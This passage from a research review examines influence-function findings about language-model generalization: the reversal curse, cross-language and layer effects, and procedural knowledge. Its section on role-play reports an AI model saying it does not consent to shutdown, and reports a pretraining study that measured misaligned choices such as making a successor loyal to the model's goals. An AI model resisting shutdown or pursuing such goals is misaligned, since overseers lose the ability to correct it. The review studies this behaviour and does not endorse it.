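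For language models, they used TRAK scores from smaller models to choose pretraining data for a model with 760 million parameters. This data gave much better results than random data on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The advantage began to shrink once the smaller model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, whereas losses still correlated well across a factor of 175.

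Differences other than size also matter. When Paulo and colleagues used models from different families to rank bad advice, the rankings often agreed only weakly, so a stand-in should probably share the large model's architecture and training data.

The largest models in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues each took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, roughly 3,600 times fewer than OLMo 3 7B. Dai and colleagues cite the study as a reason to think their own approach may also work for larger models. But they point out that, according to Grosse and colleagues, the most influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the query. The sentences that teach a small model a grammatical rule may therefore not be the ones that matter most to a large model.

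## How far findings about generalization have been checked

Grosse and colleagues drew several conclusions about generalization from influence scores rather than retraining. One is that larger models learn from text that shares fewer words with the query. Other researchers have since tested some of these conclusions by training models, most thoroughly the one about word order.

### Reading the top-ranked sequences

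Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries ranged from a simple fact about inflation to conversations in which an AI assistant solved a math problem or objected to being shut down. Many of the assistant's answers came from a larger, fine-tuned model. For these answers, the scores estimate which pretraining text made the answer more likely in a smaller model that had not been fine-tuned. They don't show why the larger model gave that answer.

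Scoring the whole corpus for one query would take about as much computation as pretraining. One shortcut was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential text with different wording. For most of the analysis, the group instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each and scored them for many queries at once. They compressed each query gradient to a low-rank approximation so that the gradients would fit in memory, which barely changed the scores. The scan still covered only part of the corpus, so it probably missed some sequences with higher scores.

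The researchers then read the top-ranked sequences and looked for patterns. They usually skipped sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, so the published examples may look more sensible than the full ranking. They don't know whether the influence of the skipped sequences was real or an error. Paid workers also summarized the top sequences for seven queries and found most of them relevant.

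Top-ranked sequences that look relevant are weak evidence that the scores are accurate. Only the smallest language model's scores were compared with the PBRF, and that model's top-ranked sequences often looked irrelevant.

### Word order and the reversal curse

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top-ranked sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", by writing new training sentences and computing the influence each would have on the query. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the fact then had almost no further effect, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

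The same pattern appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one training text had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. The Mandarin alone had an influence of 0.020, so adding the English raised the influence by 0.096 when it came first but only 0.010 when it came second.

They suggest that a model uses its lower layers to represent the words it has read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. Learning to predict a name would then change different parameters from learning to predict what follows it. They also warn that influence functions describe small changes around the trained parameters, so full training might still teach a model to reverse facts in ways the scores can't capture.

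In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the order in which a fact is stated in training affects recall. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. Some statements put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. When asked for the person who fits a description, the 175-billion-parameter version gave the right name 96.7% of the time if training had put the description first, and never if training had put the name first.

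Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the correct name and a random one for four model sizes with three seeds each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 comparisons. The random names came from the same fine-tuning data, so any boost from having seen a name would cancel out. The comparison therefore isolates the connection between name and description, which the influence scores suggest the model fails to learn.

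Changing the training settings, adding other facts in both orders and using a larger dataset did not help the models reverse facts they had learned in training. Llama models with 7 to 30 billion parameters also failed on a similar task with instructions. The models could nearly always reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the problem was in learning from training data. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given that parent, named the child only 33% of the time. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence because the model's training data is not public and the second test used only parents that GPT-4 had already named.

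These are fine-tuning experiments, while the influence scores concern pretraining. However, Berglund and colleagues point out that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same complete failure in models trained from scratch on synthetic data. Berglund and colleagues describe their own experiment as confirming a prediction "closely related" to the one that follows from the influence scores. This seems fair, since they tested the claim by training models on one order and measuring behavior on the other. Their result doesn't test the size of any influence score or cover translation.

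The result also isn't evidence that EK-FAC is better than simpler gradient methods. The two orders make a model predict different tokens, so a plain dot product of gradients might fall in the same way. BM25 wouldn't show the effect, since it ignores word order.

### When models can learn to reverse a fact

Later work shows that the reversal curse depends on how a model trains and how it represents its input. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same computation. The researchers argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of ordinary text, because rare facts may appear in only one order.

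*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the reversal failure to the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. It also notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid test, because the reversed statement has to follow from the original. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model trained to predict the next token on forward statements alone scores the right reversed answer no higher than any other. This matches the result for random names.

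Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that standard transformers can learn reversal if each person or relation has its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. The training data included both directions of every fact for one group of entities, but only one direction for another. The models reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98 on the missing directions. Wang and Sun think models fail with ordinary names partly because they represent an entity differently when reading about it and when predicting it, which is close to the explanation based on lower and upper layers.

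*RECALL* (2025) reports that reversal failed in an experiment with 20,000 synthetic pairs, even when the training data included examples of it. Its conclusion that next-token training can't achieve reversal is too broad, because reversal succeeded with separate vectors. For ordinary text, though, the influence scores were directionally correct.

### Role-play and text about AI

Grosse and colleagues looked at three answers in which the assistant seemed to play a misaligned AI. In one, it said that it enjoyed living and did not consent to being shut down. For that answer, the 52-billion-parameter model's top-ranked sequence was a story in which the computer Hal asks a spaceship's crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. For the other two answers, a plan to make paperclips and an answer about becoming superintelligent, most of the top sequences were articles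 about the dangers of powerful AI.

They concluded that the model was imitating characters and descriptions from its training data, not planning how to reach a goal of its own. They called their evidence against planning weak, because if a model had learned to plan from many examples, no single example would necessarily rank high.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One version of the data left out documents flagged by a keyword list, 9.3% of the main pretraining data. Two others kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to the model's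 own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 45% | 40% |
| Without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| All text, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| All text, plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

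This is a real counterfactual, and it supports the general claim that text about AI affects how a model acts when told that it is an AI. The effect of filtering is less certain than it looks in the table. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their error bars cover different wordings of the prompt but not different seeds. On the article scenarios, the model trained on all the text was also not far from the 50% that random guessing would give.

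The experiment doesn't test the influence rankings, because it used a list of keywords to choose which documents to remove. The list would have left in the story about the man in the desert, for example, and taken out neutral articles about AI. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the models were imitating or planning. If they simply copied characters from their training data, stories of misaligned AI should have changed their choices in the textbook scenarios, as stories of aligned AI did, but the stories of misaligned AI had no effect there. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained on the extra stories of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on all the ordinary text.

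*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts from a similar view, that models learn many personas from their corpus and that later training combines some of them into an assistant. It adds first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Like the synthetic stories, these reflections can show that new text can shape a persona, but not which existing text produced the original one.

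### Influence spread over many documents

An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence to the training data should multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found no scores above 1 and few above 0.1. The answers contained far more information than any one sequence with such a low score could have supplied, so the researchers concluded that many sequences had contributed. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the contributions were very uneven, with the top 1% of sequences accounting for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

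They also concluded that typical answers are not copies of training text. To check that their method could detect copying, they used six famous passages as queries, and the top-ranked sequences always contained the passage. But the highest score for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* was 0.009, lower than the top scores for several answers that the model had not copied. Low scores can't rule out memorization, because a model can memorize a quotation that appears on thousands of pages even though each page has almost no influence. Their conclusion is better supported by the fact that they found no near-identical text among the top sequences for ordinary answers.

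Ruis and colleagues found a similarly uneven distribution in two other models, but they used the same method, so their result agrees with the finding without testing it independently. The grammar experiments of Dai and colleagues come closer to an independent test, because sentences ranked below the top 20,000 still affected accuracy. But those models were small, and the queries were large sets of sentences instead of single answers.

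STRIDE produces a very different result, with only a few dozen nonzero scores for a typical query. But it is designed to find a small set of examples, so the low count partly reflects its design. A better way to measure how widely influence is spread would be to choose one answer, remove increasingly large groups of its top-ranked documents from the training data, and retrain the model each time.

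### Abstraction, languages and layers

In two queries, the sequences shown for the smallest model (810 million parameters) shared words with the query, while those for the largest (52 billion) dealt with a related subject. In the first query, the assistant warns that trading safety for helpfulness would lead to "a race to the bottom". The smallest model's top-ranked sequence was a comment about parody that contained the same phrase, and the largest model's was a text on designing safe objectives for AI agents. The second query was a math problem about selling clips. For the smallest model, the researchers skipped five sequences that only repeated words such as "add" before showing one from a court case about elevator clips. The largest model's second-ranked sequence explained how to calculate an average number of friends. The difference was smaller for simple facts, because even the smallest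 model's top sequences often contained the answer.

Part of the trend in these examples could come from the loss function. A larger model is probably more confident that "to the bottom" follows "a race", and Yu and colleagues showed that confident predictions contribute little to a cross-entropy gradient. Matching phrases would then lose influence as models grow, even if the models did not generalize more abstractly. Recomputing the scores with log-odds would show how much of the trend this explains.

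The grammar experiments also show that small models learn from more than matching words. Those experiments used only one model size, so this result is consistent with a trend toward abstraction as models get larger. To test the trend, researchers could train small and large models without the texts that match a query in theme but not in wording, and see whether performance on the query drops more in the large models.

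The evidence about generalization across languages comes from two queries, one about shutdown and one about the composition of water. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences with the highest scores for each query, translated the query into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same sequences again. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size.

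However, the researchers chose the ten sequences separately for each model. The smallest model's sequences ranked high on the shutdown query because they shared English words with it, so they would be expected to lose influence when the query was in Korean. The result is therefore not independent of the one about abstraction. Scoring the largest model's sequences on the smallest model would help separate the two results.

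Other evidence about languages relies on attribution too. Ruis and colleagues often found the answer to an English factual question in influential documents in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. *How do languages influence each other?* (2023) applied TracIn to models fine-tuned on several languages. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) describes this approach as measuring how many of the most influential examples for one language come from each of the others. The rankings are consistent with the idea that models share information between languages, but they don't test it directly. An experimenter could do so by pretraining models of several sizes with certain facts only in English and asking about those facts in Korean.

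The claim about layers also rests on the scores. EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so each score is the sum of a separate contribution from each layer. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for math, code and translation. When Grosse and colleagues used only the middle layers to score sequences for the inflation query, the top result discussed the trade deficit and consumer confidence but did not mention the Consumer Price Index. When they used only the upper or lower layers, the top results contained that phrase.

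They see this as consistent with earlier work on editing facts in language models, which located knowledge in the middle layers. The agreement is partial, because their own scores for simple facts were highest in the upper layers. The analysis also leaves out the attention layers. A direct test would block the updates from selected documents in some layers during training and measure what the model fails to learn.

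### Procedural knowledge in reasoning

Ruis and colleagues asked whether models solve math problems by retrieving answers or by applying methods they have learned. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents for 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

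Documents that influenced one question tended to influence other questions that needed the same procedure with different numbers. This correlation appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task, and was strongest for slopes in the larger model. It was mostly absent between factual questions, and for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no calculation. The control result is good evidence that superficial similarity doesn't explain all of the correlation, though some of it seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps.

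The researchers emphasize that the correlations are highly significant, with p-values below 0.00000004. With 5 million independent documents, a correlation of only 0.0025 would reach that level. The size of the correlations matters much more, but the main text shows it only as colors in a plot.

They also looked for the answers among the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question. The 7-billion-parameter model's top documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The top documents for reasoning questions often contained a method instead. For example, code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Code was also overrepresented among the most influential documents for reasoning.

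The absence of answers near the top of the rankings is informative only if the sample contained them. A search of part of the sample found at least one of the needed steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so for arithmetic the sample did contain answers, and the method ranked them low. For slopes and equations, the search found only three steps in total.

Ruis and colleagues consider the opposite conclusion, that the models depend on rare documents missing from a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. The rankings would then show only the less important documents. They think this is unlikely because the top documents are so relevant and the correlations are absent for the control questions. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for simple subtraction and multiplication.

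A more serious possibility is that the method misses very common answers. A statement like "7 − 4 = 3" may appear so often that the model predicts the 3 with near certainty. That token would then add almost nothing to a document's gradient, so documents containing the statement could rank low even if the model had memorized the answer. Before searching for answers, the group divided each document's score by the length of its gradient. This corrects for documents with small gradients overall, but it doesn't restore the weight of one confidently predicted token among 512. This wouldn't explain why documents about slopes rank high, but it could explain why the answers to simple arithmetic are missing.

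One of their results also fits poorly with the idea that reasoning draws on a wider range of documents. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for more of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. They suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, but add that the difference could be noise.

No published pretraining run appears to have tested the conclusion. The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper showed that EK-FAC finds examples that affect accuracy, but the researchers did not separate procedures from answers. Three later papers bear on the idea without testing it:

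- Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used influence functions to study fine-tuning data. Their scores suggested using harder math problems and easier coding tasks. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on such a mixture raised its accuracy on a math competition from 10% to 20%. The competition has 30 problems, so this is a gain of about three, and the change concerned difficulty, not procedures.
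- *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models gain more from procedural guidance than from facts when they receive either along with a question. This concerns what a model can use, not what it learned from.
- *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) improved pretraining by adding as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of abstract, structured data. That data differs greatly from the web pages and code that ranked high for slope questions.

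Researchers could test the conclusion directly by pretraining one model without documents that explain how to calculate a slope and another without documents that contain the answers to particular slope problems. If Ruis and colleagues are right, the first model should do worse on new problems than a model trained on all the documents, and the second should do about as well.

### The checks compared

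In the table, "scores only" marks findings that rest on influence scores without a retraining test.

| Finding | Kind of check | Result | Largest model checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the order of a fact removes its influence | Fine-tuning on one order and testing the other | Right name given 96.7% of the time with matching order, never with reversed order | 175 billion parameters |
| Role-play comes from similar text | Pretraining with and without most text about AI, one run each | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%; imitation not separated from planning | 6.9 billion |
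| Influence is spread over many documents | Pretraining without top-ranked sentences, for grammar only | Damage kept growing beyond the top 20,000 sentences | 67 million |
| Larger models draw on more abstract matches | Comparison of four model sizes | Fewer shared words in larger models | 52 billion, scores only |
| Influence between languages grows with size | Translation of two queries into Korean and Turkish | English text had more influence in larger models | 52 billion, scores only |
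| Layers play different roles | Scores split by layer | Middle layers gave the most abstract matches | 52 billion, scores only |
| Reasoning draws on procedural knowledge | Fine-tuning without top-ranked examples, which tests the scores but not this conclusion | Accuracy fell more than after random removal | 7 billion |
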